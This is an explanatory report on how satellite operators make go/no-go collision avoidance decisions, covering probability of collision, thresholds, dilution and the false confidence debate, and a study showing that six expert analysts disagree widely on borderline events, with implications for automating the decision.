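# AI go/no-go decisions in satellite collision avoidance: borderline cases and how they are evaluated

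## What does a go/no-go decision rest on?

Satellite collision avoidance means keeping spacecraft clear of other objects in orbit, such as working satellites, spent rocket stages and fragments of earlier break-ups. It relies on tracking networks to forecast where two objects will be several days ahead, and the error in that forecast can exceed the distance between them. When a forecast shows another object passing close to a satellite, the operator has to choose between moving the satellite (a "go") and leaving it on its path (a "no-go").

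Operators face this choice constantly. *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations*, by Ravi, Frueh and colleagues, reports that by March 2025 surveillance networks had catalogued over 39,000 objects, and that more than 43,000 close approaches a month in low Earth orbit carried a collision probability above one in a million. Collisions between catalogued objects are very rare, but one destroyed the communications satellite Iridium 33 and the defunct Cosmos 2251 in 2009. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge*, by Uriot, Abay and colleagues (2020), lists it among the events that convinced most operators to make avoidance manoeuvres routine.

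### From first warning to last decision point

Operators call a predicted close approach a conjunction. Nearly all operators start from US Space Command's object catalogue, according to NASA's handbook of best practices (2026). Software moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the satellite's predicted path and flags every object whose path enters it. This step, called screening, runs at least once a day and as often as every eight hours. For satellites in low orbits, NASA advises operators to submit a seven-day forecast of the satellite's path, including any planned manoeuvres.

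Each flagged approach produces a conjunction data message (CDM), a file in a standard format that gives the time of closest approach (TCA), the positions and velocities of both objects at that moment, and the uncertainty of each. Repeated screenings usually produce a series of CDMs for one event. *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence*, by Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith, gives the usual rate as three a day, starting about seven days before TCA. According to the paper, starting earlier is of little use because atmospheric drag makes longer forecasts too inaccurate to act on.

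A full week at that pace would give about 21 messages, but real events often have fewer. The European Space Agency (ESA) released an archive of 15,321 events from 2015 to 2019. Uriot and colleagues count an average of 13 CDMs per event in that archive, with a range of one to 23. High-risk events in NASA's records average fewer than seven.

Suppose a satellite's first CDM warns of a close approach by a piece of debris a week later. At first the uncertainty is very large and the computed risk is low. The uncertainty shrinks as radars track the debris again and the forecast has fewer days to cover. According to Hejduk and Snow (2024) in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, the risk then usually climbs for some days, peaks, and drops steeply once better data show that the objects will miss each other. If the encounter is truly dangerous, the risk does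 not drop this way.

The operator would like to wait for that drop but has to decide while there is still time to carry out the manoeuvre. NASA calls the last such moment the "maneuver commitment point". Ravi and colleagues surveyed five organisations, including ESA and the German and Korean space agencies, and found that the last CDM each used for its decision came between 12 and 48 hours before TCA. For the satellite in the example, that means some time between Saturday and Sunday.

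An early manoeuvre uses less fuel than a late one with the same effect, because a small push has days to build up into a large change of position. But it is also more likely to turn out unnecessary. NASA offers no general rule for this trade-off and notes that staffing, or the disruption a large late manoeuvre would cause, often decides the timing. Acting early is not always possible. A solar storm, for example, can change the drag on an object so abruptly that a conjunction first appears within eight hours of TCA.

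### From positions to a probability

The miss distance is the straight-line distance between the two objects at TCA. Engineers split it into radial (towards or away from the Earth), along-track (forwards or backwards along the orbit) and normal (sideways, out of the orbital plane) components, measured from the operator's own satellite. The split matters because uncertainty differs greatly by direction. In the decision rules that Ravi and colleagues drew from working analysts, the cut-off for radial uncertainty is 100 metres, and the along-track cut-offs are 10 and 18 kilometres. A radial gap of 500 metres is therefore far more reassuring than an equal along-track gap.

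The covariance is the matrix that holds these uncertainties and describes how errors in different directions are correlated. It can be pictured as an ellipsoid around the predicted position. Its size and shape both strongly affect the computed risk, according to *An analysis tool for collision avoidance manoeuvres using aerodynamic drag* (2023). The last input is the hard-body radius, which analysts calculate by enclosing each object in a sphere and adding the two radii. For debris, the size is usually an estimate.

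Operators use these quantities to compute the probability of collision (Pc), the chance that the two objects touch. NASA's *Appendix N. Pc Calculation Approaches* (2024) describes the most common method, which engineers developed for the Space Shuttle and published in 1992. Operators subtract one object's position from the other's to get a miss vector, then add the two covariances and assign all the uncertainty to the debris. They assign the combined size of both objects to the satellite, which they model as a single sphere with the hard-body radius. A collision then means the debris lies in the path this sphere sweeps out.

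The objects usually pass each other at more than 10 kilometres per second. The encounter is over so fast that one can treat both paths as straight and the uncertainty as frozen. The sphere therefore sweeps out a straight tube, which NASA compares to a soda straw. How far along the tube the debris lies makes no difference, since the sphere will reach that point anyway, and so one of the three dimensions drops out. What remains is a plane at right angles to the relative velocity. On it lie a circle of radius R, for the size of the objects, and a bell-shaped hill of probability, for their relative position. Pc is the share of the hill that stands over the circle:

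Pc = [1 / √det(2πC)] · ∬ exp(−½ rᵀC⁻¹r) dx dy

Here C is the combined covariance in the plane, r is the position of a point relative to the peak of the probability density, and the integral runs over the circle, whose centre lies at the miss distance d from that peak.

The integral needs a computer, but a simple case shows how it behaves. Let the uncertainty be the same in both directions of the plane, with standard deviation σ, a special case that *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017) also uses to study how Pc responds to uncertainty. The height of the hill at distance d is then exp(−d²/2σ²) / 2πσ². If the objects are small compared with σ, that height hardly changes across the circle, and one can multiply it by the circle's area, πR²:

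Pc ≈ (R²/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

With a hard-body radius of 10 metres, a miss distance of 500 metres and a σ of 500 metres, the first factor is 100/500,000, or 0.0002, and the second is exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Their product is about 1.2e-4, or roughly 1 in 8,000.

Small changes to the inputs can change the decision. If better tracking cuts σ to 100 metres and the miss distance stays at 500, Pc falls to about 2e-8 and no manoeuvre is needed. If the analyst instead halves the estimated hard-body radius to 5 metres, Pc falls to a quarter of its value, about 3e-5. That would take the event below the threshold most operators use, even though nothing in orbit has changed.

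ESA estimates risk with algorithms of this kind, such as Alfriend and Akella's, which also treats the density as constant across the hard-body radius. *Aerodynamic Collision Avoidance Manoeuvres in Very Low Earth Orbit* (2026) reports that this approximation diverges from more exact methods when the risk is large. The full two-dimensional integral also has limits, because it assumes that the two objects' errors are independent and normally distributed, that velocity errors are negligible, that the paths are straight, and that the encounter is a single brief event. NASA finds that most conjunctions in low orbit meet these conditions, and it uses slower methods for the rest.

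### Where the threshold comes from

Before the probability of collision (Pc) came into use, analysts had only the miss distance. They could not tell whether a 500-metre miss was safe or dangerous, so they set very wide limits and manoeuvred far too often. Hejduk and Snow recall that the false alarms restricted collision avoidance to special circumstances. Pc made a tighter limit possible, so someone had to choose one.

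Operators normally manoeuvre when the probability of collision (Pc) exceeds a reaction threshold, usually set at 1 in 10,000 (1e-4). Engineers who worked on the rule for the International Space Station weighed the remaining risk from conjunctions below the threshold against the extra manoeuvres needed under a stricter one. NASA reports "broad convergence" on the figure and defends it as a sustainable balance between safety and disruption to missions. Uriot and colleagues are less enthusiastic and observe that operators have come to apply it by default.

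ESA's missions in low orbit use thresholds between 1e-5 and 1e-4. The right setting depends on the satellite, the size of the objects that threaten it, and how much of its lifetime risk the operator wants to remove. A lower threshold removes more of that risk but requires more manoeuvres. Of the five organisations that Ravi and colleagues surveyed, four use 1e-4 and one uses a higher threshold, 1e-3.

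Staff begin to watch an event at a notification threshold, which is lower than the reaction threshold. ESA typically sets it ten times lower. NASA's *Close Approach Risk Assessment* gives a wider margin, with staff watching events from a Pc of 1e-7 and acting from 1e-4. Operators need the lower threshold because Pc tends to rise before it falls, and because a manoeuvre takes time to prepare. An operator who first looked at an event when its Pc crossed 1e-4 might have only hours left to design and check a manoeuvre.

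A threshold also needs a default for cases in which the data are too poor to trust. NASA presumes a miss and acts only on good evidence of danger. Some statisticians would instead presume a collision and require evidence of safety. Hejduk and Snow, both practitioners, object that a manoeuvre based on bad data may not reduce the risk. They add that operators already face a much larger risk from untracked objects. In a simulated catalogue of 300,000 objects in low orbit big enough to disable a satellite, only about 25,000 were of the kind that networks track. Their first objection is stronger, because the amount of untracked debris is a poor reason to ignore an object that has been detected, however poorly. They accept that the default should depend on how many dangerous events and how many false alarms each policy produces.

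### What a wrong decision costs

A wrong no-go can lead to the loss of the satellite. According to Uriot and colleagues, a collision with any object more than 10 centimetres across will most likely destroy an active satellite. If the object is heavy and fast enough, both it and the satellite break up completely and leave several thousand fragments larger than 5 centimetres, which endanger other satellites in similar orbits. A light piece of debris may only leave a crater in the larger body and produce far fewer fragments, but NASA presumes that the mission is lost either way.

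A wrong go decision uses fuel, which shortens the satellite's working life. It also interrupts the satellite's work and puts it on a path nobody has screened. NASA recommends a manoeuvre large enough to reduce Pc to about 3.2e-6, roughly one-thirtieth of the threshold, and a fresh screening to check that no other conjunction on the new path has a Pc above 1e-4. If a request just misses a screening run, the results can take up to 16 hours, when the margin is only 12 to 48 hours. If the other object is an active satellite, its operator may be planning a manoeuvre too, and the two manoeuvres together can cause a collision.

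If the probabilities are accurate, an operator who manoeuvres for events at exactly 1e-4 will do so ten thousand times, on average, for every collision avoided. This is a reason not to manoeuvre whenever in doubt, even though in any single event a collision would be far worse than an unnecessary manoeuvre.

### Written rules and learned classifiers

Software already handles most of the steps before and after the decision. It screens the catalogue, propagates positions and covariances to TCA, computes the risk and, if the decision is go, plans an efficient manoeuvre. Some operators, including SpaceX, also let software make the decision. Many others leave it to analysts, and three of the five organisations surveyed by Ravi and colleagues have an analyst on call around the clock.

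Analysts said people still make the decision mainly because the stakes are high. They also cited factors that are hard to quantify, data that fluctuate from one conjunction data message (CDM) to the next, and coordination with other operators, which still happens person to person. Four of the five organisations nonetheless wanted automation as soon as possible, and the fifth thought it would be valuable later, though two saw it as a filter or second opinion for the analyst.

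One kind of automation is a fixed rule, where a person writes down the conditions and the software applies them. Ravi and colleagues derived several such rules from an analyst's answers. One gives a go if any of the last three CDMs has a Pc above 1e-3. Another gives a go if the miss distance is under 500 metres, the radial separation is under 100 metres and Pc is above 6e-5. A rule may be crude or badly chosen, but anyone can read it, and the same inputs always lead to the same answer for the same stated reason.

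A learned classifier gets its go/no-go conditions from examples, not from rules that developers write. Developers collect past or simulated conjunctions, label each with the correct answer, and use an algorithm to adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. Any mistakes in the examples carry over into the boundary between go and no-go. Ravi and colleagues trained such a model, a neural network designed for sequences, on 6,400 simulated events. It takes ten quantities from each of three successive CDMs and returns a single score, which the software turns into go or no-go. The "correct" answer was go whenever the simulated objects truly passed within 50 metres of each other, whatever Pc had been beforehand.

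Once trained, such a model is as repeatable as a rule but much harder to inspect. Mashiku and colleagues want operators to be able to check a model's reasoning against their own procedures before they act on it. Operators can check the 1e-3 rule by reading one line, but the network's reasoning is spread across tens of thousands of numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

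## Why are some conjunctions borderline?

Most conjunctions need no judgement. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman) reports that the great majority of close approaches found by screening have a probability of collision (Pc) so small that the computer rounds it to zero in every message.

A few conjunctions are much harder to decide. The probability of collision (Pc) may be near the threshold, or Pc or the covariance may jump from one conjunction data message (CDM) to the next. Pc may also be low only because the objects' positions are poorly known, which engineers call dilution. In other cases, the data may look wrong. These problems call for different responses, because an operator with good data and a Pc at the threshold can decide either way at nearly the same risk, while one with bad data may not know the risk.

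### At the threshold, or jumping across it

Near the threshold, a small change in an estimated input can change the decision. In the earlier example with a Pc of about 1.2e-4, estimating the hard-body radius at 9 metres instead of 10 lowers Pc to 9.8e-5 and changes the decision from go to no-go.

NASA has a method for showing how uncertain a collision probability (Pc) is. *Operational Implementation of a Pc Uncertainty Construct for Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis*, by Newman, Hejduk and Johnson, describes a calculation that uses the uncertainty in the covariances and the hard-body radius to produce a distribution of possible Pc values instead of a single value. When that distribution straddles the 1e-4 threshold, the operator cannot tell which side the event belongs on. This matters little for risk, which is almost the same at 9e-5 as at 1.1e-4, but it makes decisions less consistent,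 because two careful analysts can start from the same messages and reach opposite answers.

Pc also changes when new tracking data shift the predicted miss distance, usually by a little. With a radius of 10 metres and a position uncertainty σ of 200 metres, a predicted miss of 500 metres gives a Pc of 5.5e-5 and a miss of 400 metres gives 1.7e-4, so a shift of 100 metres takes the event over the threshold. That shift is only half of σ and is not suspicious. A shift of 1,000 metres, five times σ, would mean that either the earlier covariance was too small or something has happened to one of the objects, such as a manoeuvre or a sudden change in drag.

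### Dilution

Pc can cross the threshold even if the predicted miss never changes. Keep the hard-body radius R at 10 metres and the miss distance d at 500 metres, and let σ fall as radars collect more data:

| σ | Pc | Decision at a threshold of 1e-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 4.4e-5 | no-go |
| 500 m | 1.2e-4 | go |
| 354 m | 1.5e-4 (the maximum) | go |
| 200 m | 5.5e-5 | no-go |
| 100 m | 2e-8 | no-go |

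Pc rises through 1e-4 when σ is about 590 metres and drops back through it at about 240 metres.

The cause lies in the shape of the probability hill over the encounter plane. A large σ makes the hill broad and low, so little of it stands over the hard-body circle. As σ falls, the hill grows taller and Pc climbs. Eventually the hill becomes so narrow that the circle, 500 metres from the peak, lies beyond its foot, and Pc collapses. To find the turning point, one sets the derivative of the simplified Pc formula with respect to σ to zero. The answer is σ = d/√2, the same ratio at which Hejduk and Snow place the peak. Putting it back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

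Pc(max) = R² / (e · d²) ≈ 0.37 · (R/d)²

In the simple case where the uncertainty is equal in both directions and the radius is 10 metres, Pc cannot exceed 1e-4 if the predicted miss distance is more than about 607 metres, however good or bad the tracking is.

Engineers call an event robust when σ is below the value at which Pc peaks, and diluted when σ is above it. In the table, Pc is low in both regions (5.5e-5 at 200 metres and 4.4e-5 at 1,000 metres), so a rule based only on Pc would treat the two alike. But the tracking gives good reason to expect a miss in the robust case, while in the diluted case we learn very little from it. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. If we know that the cars are at opposite sides, we can be confident that they are not next to each other. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still probably not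 next to each other, but only because two cars in a large car park rarely are.

Pc usually rises before it falls because a conjunction starts out diluted and passes the peak as the time of closest approach (TCA) nears. An operator who must decide before the peak has only the diluted Pc to use. Sometimes Pc does not fall before TCA, even when the objects miss each other. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) describes a close pass between TIMED, a working satellite that cannot manoeuvre, and the defunct Cosmos 2221. Pc kept rising to high levels up to TCA, but the two did not collide.

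### Maximum Pc and the factor K

When an event is diluted, an analyst can calculate how high Pc might go if the tracking improved. Using a method S. Alfano published in 2005, the analyst shrinks the covariance step by step, keeping its shape and the predicted miss fixed, until Pc stops rising. This peak is called the maximum Pc, and for the event in the table it is 1.5e-4 regardless of the current σ.

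Hejduk and colleagues applied the method to two events from NASA's archive. One had a calculated Pc of 6.3e-9 and a maximum of 4.6e-6, so it stayed below the threshold even in the worst case. The other had a calculated Pc of 6.9e-7, which also looks harmless, but its maximum of 4.6e-4 was above the threshold.

The covariance scaling factor, K, is the number by which one would have to multiply the uncertainty to reach the maximum Pc. According to Ravi and colleagues, K below 1 means dilution. At a σ of 1,000 metres, K is 0.35 if it multiplies σ, or 0.125 if it multiplies the covariance matrix, whose entries are squared distances. At 200 metres, K is above 1 in both cases, because the uncertainty would have to grow to reach the maximum.

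Dilution often has no practical effect, and Hejduk and Snow grade it accordingly. They call the event at a σ of 500 metres "formally diluted" and attach no importance to the dilution, because the calculated Pc and the maximum differ by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude. An event is "significantly diluted" if the gap is larger but the maximum is still below the threshold. The event at 1,000 metres is "critically diluted" because its calculated Pc is below the threshold (no-go) but its maximum is above it (go).

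They counted these grades in the CDMs that NASA received from October 2018 to December 2023. One day before TCA, each satellite with a lowest altitude between 600 and 800 kilometres had about 30 significantly diluted events a year and about 1.1 critically diluted ones. The calculated Pc exceeded 1e-4 about 1.1 times a year as well. Between 350 and 500 kilometres, there were about 3.5 critically diluted events a year and 7.8 with a Pc above 1e-4. Dilution therefore seldom changes the decision, but in the higher band it does so about as often as Pc is high enough to warrant a manoeuvre.

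Maximum Pc is a rough warning rather than a true upper limit. The method assumes that the predicted miss distance and the shape of the covariance will stay the same, but Hejduk and colleagues point out that new tracking typically changes both. If the next update halved the miss distance from 500 to 250 metres, the maximum would quadruple to 5.9e-4.

### The false confidence theorem

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson argue in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* that the problem is using Pc as a measure of risk at all. They start from the fact that the uncertainty is in the estimate of the orbit, not in the orbit itself. Suppose two satellites are certain to collide, and one of them is tumbling and can fire its thruster only in a random direction. A stronger push makes the satellites safer because it changes that satellite's orbit. Recomputing the orbits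 from worse data lowers Pc in the same way once the uncertainty passes the level at which Pc is highest, even though neither orbit has changed.

Probabilities must add up to one, so any belief that an analyst withholds from "collision" automatically goes to "no collision", even when poor data should make the analyst hesitate to believe either. The theorem generalizes this. Given any level of belief short of certainty, such as 99.9%, and any frequency short of always, such as 99 times in 100, some false statement will receive at least that much belief at least that often. This holds for the continuous probability distributions in ordinary use. The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution can hardly put any probability inside it. The statement "the true value lies outside this region" is false, but it receives nearly all the belief.

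One can always draw a region around the true value so small that the analysis will give a high probability to the false statement that the value lies outside it. For most questions this doesn't matter, and Balch and colleagues accept that users must check case by case. It does matter in conjunction assessment, where the small region is the set of positions in which the objects collide. When σ is ten times the combined radius of the objects, an analyst will always compute at least a 99.5% chance of a miss, even for two objects on a collision course.

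A short calculation shows how large the effect is. Suppose the objects will in truth meet centre to centre. The predicted miss d is then pure error, and the factor exp(−d²/2σ²) in the Pc formula is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Pc is this factor multiplied by R²/2σ². The chance that Pc falls below a threshold T, so that the operator misses the collision, is therefore

P(missed) = 2Tσ² / R²

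up to a limit of 1. With a radius of 10 metres and a threshold of 1e-4, that is 2% at a σ of 100 metres, 8% at 200 metres and 50% at 500 metres. Above about 707 metres the operator misses every direct hit, because even a predicted miss of zero gives a Pc below the threshold.

The formula agrees with the published simulations. Balch and colleagues tested a threshold of 4.4e-4, which NASA applied to high-risk events at the time. They found that it detects 91.2% of direct hits when σ is ten times the combined radius, 64.8% at twenty times, and none beyond about 34 times. Carpenter and colleagues drew 10,000 predictions for a direct hit with a σ of 100 metres and a radius of 10 metres, and 2% of them had a Pc below 1e-4. A threshold of 1e-4 would therefore miss such a collision 2% of the time, which is 200 times the one in 10,000 that its value might suggest.

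Lowering the threshold only partly solves the problem, because the right value depends on the data and so differs from one event to the next. Balch and colleagues propose instead manoeuvring whenever the uncertainty ellipsoids of the two objects overlap. They show that this would limit the risk of a missed collision to a level the operator chooses.

### The reply from NASA's analysts

Hejduk, Snow and Newman wrote their paper for NASA's Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis programme (CARA), which monitors the agency's uncrewed satellites. In their scheme, a low collision probability (Pc) means "safe" only in the robust region. They concede that in the diluted region it supports no conclusion. A Pc above the threshold means "risky" in both regions, since in the diluted region it is high despite the poor data.

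An operator has to decide whether the evidence justifies moving the satellite. For that, NASA wants a collision probability (Pc) above the threshold, good orbit data and stable space weather. A diluted event, in which wide uncertainty lowers the Pc, doesn't meet the first condition if its Pc is below the threshold, so NASA's default of staying on course applies. Manoeuvres also carry risks, such as a stuck thruster, and wider uncertainty requires a larger manoeuvre.

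The paper also applies the argument from untracked debris to the Space Fence, a US radar that was due to start operating in late 2019 and to reveal many smaller objects. Only one sensor would track most of these, so their conjunctions would often be diluted. The paper calls it ironic that operators should have to dodge such objects only because the radar was on. But an operator who knows about an object can at least ask for more tracking.

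The count of extra manoeuvres is stronger evidence. The paper covers about 11,000 events from 2017 and 2018, involving twelve NASA satellites at about 700 kilometres. Two days before TCA, 48 of the diluted events had a calculated Pc above 1e-4, and 95 had a maximum Pc above that level. A version of the overlap rule set at 95% confidence would have required action on 364 of them. According to the paper, even Balch doubts that the overlap rule would be workable in operations.

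Hejduk and colleagues also rejected routine use of maximum Pc, because they expected that as the catalogue grew, doubling the number of such events would become unbearable. The later count by Hejduk and Snow weakens that objection. In the higher band, maximum Pc would add about one event per satellite per year, which they do not consider a major burden. An overlap rule set at three standard deviations would flag about 78 events per satellite per year.

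Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how often Pc stays low when a collision is coming with how often a collision is coming when Pc is low. The first happens often when σ is large. The second happens very rarely, because collisions are so rare to begin with. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that the hard-body circle typically covers about a millionth of the area that screening searches in the encounter plane. If the true miss is equally likely to fall anywhere in that area, Pc is a nearly correct estimate of how often a low-Pc conjunction ends in a collision. That assumption can be challenged, and CARA's own analysts have doubts about reading Pc as a frequency. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn that adding up Pc values may not give the true long-run number of collisions, because the derivation of Pc contains a hidden assumption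 that frequentist statisticians could dispute. Hejduk also co-wrote the paper by Carpenter and colleagues, which proposes replacing Pc with a statistical test of the miss distance.

The NASA reply makes a reasonable case for a no-go on a diluted event, but not for recording the event as safe. Software that reads only Pc cannot distinguish a diluted event from a safe one. The neural network that Ravi and colleagues trained could, since its ten inputs include maximum Pc and K.

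### Wrong covariances and solar storms

The calculations above all assume that the covariance is right. If it is wrong, Pc can be too low or too high, depending on which side of the peak the event lies. Suppose a CDM gives σ at half its true value. If the true σ is 200 metres and the CDM gives 100, Pc comes out at 2e-8 instead of 5.5e-5, and a fairly close call looks safe. If the true σ is 1,000 metres and the CDM gives 500, Pc comes out at 1.2e-4 instead of 4.4e-5, and the operator may manoeuvre unnecessarily. Analysts typically turn to maximum Pc only when K is below 1, so they would miss the first error, because the event looks robust at a stated σ of 100 metres.

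Hejduk and Snow list several causes: an orbit calculation that uses the wrong span of data, questionable tracking, and a failed space weather forecast. Each adds error that the covariance does not fully reflect. Carpenter and colleagues describe a common symptom, in which a covariance that leaves out the modelling errors that build up over many days becomes extremely long and thin in the direction of motion. Many of the algorithms that use it then run into numerical problems. Mashiku and colleagues warn that inaccurate covariances can lead operators to prioritize harmless events over real threats.

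Solar storms are especially difficult because they change drag, which can make a forecast inaccurate even if it was sound when the analyst made it. Mashiku and colleagues follow three satellites through one period of strong solar activity.

Satellite A had a high-risk warning on Day 1 for a close approach on Day 5. The warning stood until around Day 4, when an updated orbit removed it. Day 5 passed safely, but solar activity then disturbed the other object's orbit, and a conjunction with it reappeared on Day 6. It resolved without any action.

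Satellite C made a routine manoeuvre on Day 3 and had a new conjunction on Day 4, at the edge of the screening volume. This had resolved by Day 5. After the solar activity, a high-risk conjunction arose only several hours before the time of closest approach (TCA).

Satellite B received its first warning on Day 2, and by Day 3 the risk seemed to have gone. The storm came on Day 5, and the conjunction returned with a new TCA on Day 7. A no-go on Day 3 would have been reasonable given the data, but an operator who closed the case then would have had one day to reopen it and plan a manoeuvre.

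## Do experienced analysts agree on borderline cases?

In 2025, Ravi and colleagues tested whether analysts agree by giving the same 30 events to six people who make go/no-go decisions for a living. The six disagreed widely, so developers of a classifier cannot simply copy analysts' answers.

### Thirty altered events

The analysts came from ESA, the German Aerospace Center (DLR), the Korea Aerospace Research Institute, the Spanish company GMV and the US company HawkEye 360. Two of them worked for the same organisation, but the paper does not say which two.

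The events came from the test set of the ESA competition that Uriot and colleagues describe. Ravi and colleagues made them riskier by changing the hard-body radius, which raised the probability of collision (Pc) to near 1e-4. In the simplified formula, Pc grows with the square of the radius, so raising it from 1e-5 to 1e-4 takes a radius about 3.2 times as large. They also cut 0.6 days from the time to closest approach (TCA) in every conjunction data message (CDM) to mimic the urgency of real cases.

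Both changes may have caused some disagreement that real events would not. A larger radius raises Pc but doesn't change the miss distance, so an analyst who looks first at Pc sees the event as more dangerous than one who looks first at distance. If a message from 2.1 days before TCA appears to date from 1.5 days before, its covariance is probably larger than analysts are used to seeing that late.

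Ravi and colleagues also wanted hard cases, with values near the thresholds or with unusual trends. The results therefore say little about ordinary conjunctions.

Each analyst received the CDMs in the standard format, with a summary of how the main quantities changed between messages. They had to assume that the other object could not manoeuvre, that an avoidance manoeuvre could not be combined with one already scheduled, and that they had to decide on the last message, at least 1.5 days before TCA. They therefore could not coordinate with another operator or postpone the decision. For every event, they chose go or no-go, rated how critical the event looked and how easy the decision was, and wrote down their reasons.

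### How far the analysts agreed

Analysts 1 to 6 chose go for 17, 9, 14, 11, 5 and 1 of the 30 events. Analyst 6 used a reaction threshold of 1e-3, ten times the usual one, which explains why that analyst chose go only once. The other five used 1e-4 and still differed widely, choosing go for between 5 and 17 events.

The gap matters more for fuel and lost working time than for safety. If each event had a Pc of about 1e-4, the 16 extra manoeuvres that separate Analyst 1 from Analyst 6 would remove a total collision risk of about 0.0016, or 1 in 600.

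All six analysts gave the same answer for only three events. Agreement between pairs ranged from 37% to 87%. The table shows the pairs with the lowest and highest agreement. Its last two columns are calculated from the go counts.

| Analysts | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Events where both chose go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 87% | 81% | 1 |
| 4 and 5 | 80% | 59% | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | 40% | 46% | 2 |
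| 1 and 6 | 40% | 44% | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 37% | 51% | 3 |

Two analysts who rarely choose go will agree on most events whatever their reasoning. If Analysts 5 and 6 had assigned their five gos and one go at random, they would have agreed on average on (5/30 × 1/30) + (25/30 × 29/30), or 81%, of events. They actually agreed on 87%, a difference of less than two events. Analysts 3 and 4 agreed on 37%, which is below chance, but random choices would produce agreement that low about one time in nine, so this result does not show that they consistently opposed each other.

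Analysts 4 and 5 show the most convincing agreement. Analyst 5 chose go for five events, and Analyst 4 chose go for all five of them. This would happen by chance about once in 300 tries, although one such match is less surprising when there are 15 pairs to compare. One of the five was also the only event for which Analyst 6 chose go. These three analysts seem to rank events in much the same order but use different thresholds, so a common threshold might bring them into agreement.

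It would not help with Analyst 1, who manoeuvred most often but held on three of the five events where Analyst 5 manoeuvred and on the only one where Analyst 6 did. Ravi and colleagues later fitted rules to the decisions, and these allow two explanations for the Analyst 6 event. Either Pc had been above 1e-3 and had fallen below 1e-4 by the final message, or more than 1.7 days remained before TCA and Analyst 1 preferred to hold. A no-go for lack of urgency means "not yet", but the survey did not offer that answer.

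Analyst 6 chose go for only one of the 30 events, and Analyst 1 chose no-go for that one. The three unanimous decisions must therefore all have been no-gos.

Analysts agreed more when they found a case easy. Of the six events that most analysts rated easy or uncritical, five produced a clear majority. Most analysts called the sixth, Event 23, easy, but they split three against three on it, so at least one analyst on each side must have found it easy.

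The study was small, with six analysts and 30 events, and Ravi and colleagues published it as a conference paper without peer review. They suspect that an analyst may decide the same event differently on another day, but they did not show anyone an event twice to test this. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from analysts being inconsistent rather than from lasting differences between them, but probably not most of it. Two analysts with identical criteria who each got one answer in ten wrong at random would still agree on 82% of events, and errors at that rate would not explain why one analyst chose "go" once and another chose it 17 times.

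### Uncertainty as a reason to move or to hold

All six analysts ranked Pc first or second among the quantities they used. Analysts 2 and 3 ranked miss distance above it, while Analysts 4, 5 and 6 weighted Pc and time to TCA equally. Analysts 1 and 6 ignored relative velocity and encounter geometry.

The surveyed analysts differed most over what to do when the data were poor, a question that Balch's group and NASA's analysts also dispute in theory. Analysts 4 and 5 gave possible dilution as a reason to manoeuvre, since Pc might rise with a better covariance. Analyst 4 also chose go when Pc was near the threshold and the along-track uncertainty was large. Analyst 2 listed a high covariance as a reason to hold, and Analyst 3 listed unreliable uncertainties. Analysts 2 and 4 could therefore make opposite decisions about the same wide covariance.

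The fitted rules show that Analysts 4 and 5 reasoned in the same way, but Analyst 5's thresholds were stricter. For Analyst 4, an along-track uncertainty above 10 kilometres is enough for a go if Pc exceeds 6e-5. For Analyst 5, the uncertainty must exceed 18 kilometres and one of the last three Pc values must exceed 1e-4.

Analyst 5 also gave dilution as a reason not to move. When an event was highly diluted, the uncertainties were so large that only a large, expensive manoeuvre would reduce the risk. This reasoning is consistent, because a satellite can be worth moving if a small manoeuvre is enough but not if a large one is needed. But as uncertainty grows, Analyst 5 becomes more likely to choose a go and then less likely, a pattern that no single cut-off can reproduce.

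The analysts also disagreed about unstable trends. Analyst 1 chose go when Pc jumped, even if it stayed below the threshold, and when Pc was above the threshold with an inconsistent trend. Analyst 2 chose no-go when the miss distance was inconsistent. Analyst 1's reasoning is hard to follow near the threshold, because they gave a Pc that is "close to threshold but unstable" as a reason for go and a Pc with an "unreliable trend" as a reason for no-go. A programmer would have to ask how the two cases differ before writing a rule for them.

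Some analysts were willing to set aside a high Pc. Analyst 2 chose a no-go despite a high Pc if the radial separation was large, and Analyst 3 chose a no-go if the separations were stable, even when the event violated the thresholds. That is sensible when the radial position is well known. It may also be a side effect of the altered events, because an enlarged radius raises Pc without bringing the objects closer. Analyst 6 used the fewest criteria, favouring a go if Pc was above 1e-3 or the miss distance was under 100 metres and treating everything else as a no-go.

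### What the analysts think of automation

In a separate questionnaire, three of the five organisations answered that go/no-go decisions can be automated because the process is deterministic. The other two answered "maybe". The disagreement over the 30 events does not rule out a deterministic process, since each organisation could follow its own fixed procedure and still differ from the rest. But if one organisation's procedure were automated, analysts at another would disagree with some of its decisions.

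The analysts also worried about unexpected changes and about edge cases that developers might miss. Some expected that people would have to supervise the software for the foreseeable future. The worry about edge cases is well founded, because somebody automating a procedure has to write down (or label) the right answer for diluted and jumping events, and the analysts' reasons conflict on those events.

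### Merging six opinions into one

If analysts disagree, developers have to decide whose answers to train a model on. Ravi and colleagues tried merging all the answers with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources. It represents each analyst's judgment as three numbers that add up to one: support for go, support for no-go, and an undecided share that could belong to either. The undecided share avoids the problem that Balch and colleagues see in Pc, where any belief withheld from one answer counts as belief in the other.

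Ravi and colleagues set the numbers from each analyst's decision and ratings:

| Decision | How the event looked to the analyst | Was the decision easy? | Support for the decision | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | very critical | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Go | very critical | no | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Go | potentially critical | either | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No-go | potentially critical | yes | 0.90 | 0.10 |
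| No-go | potentially critical | no | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| No-go | risky but no manoeuvre needed, or uncritical | either | 0.95 | 0.05 |

No support reaches 1, because a single analyst with complete certainty would then settle the result alone.

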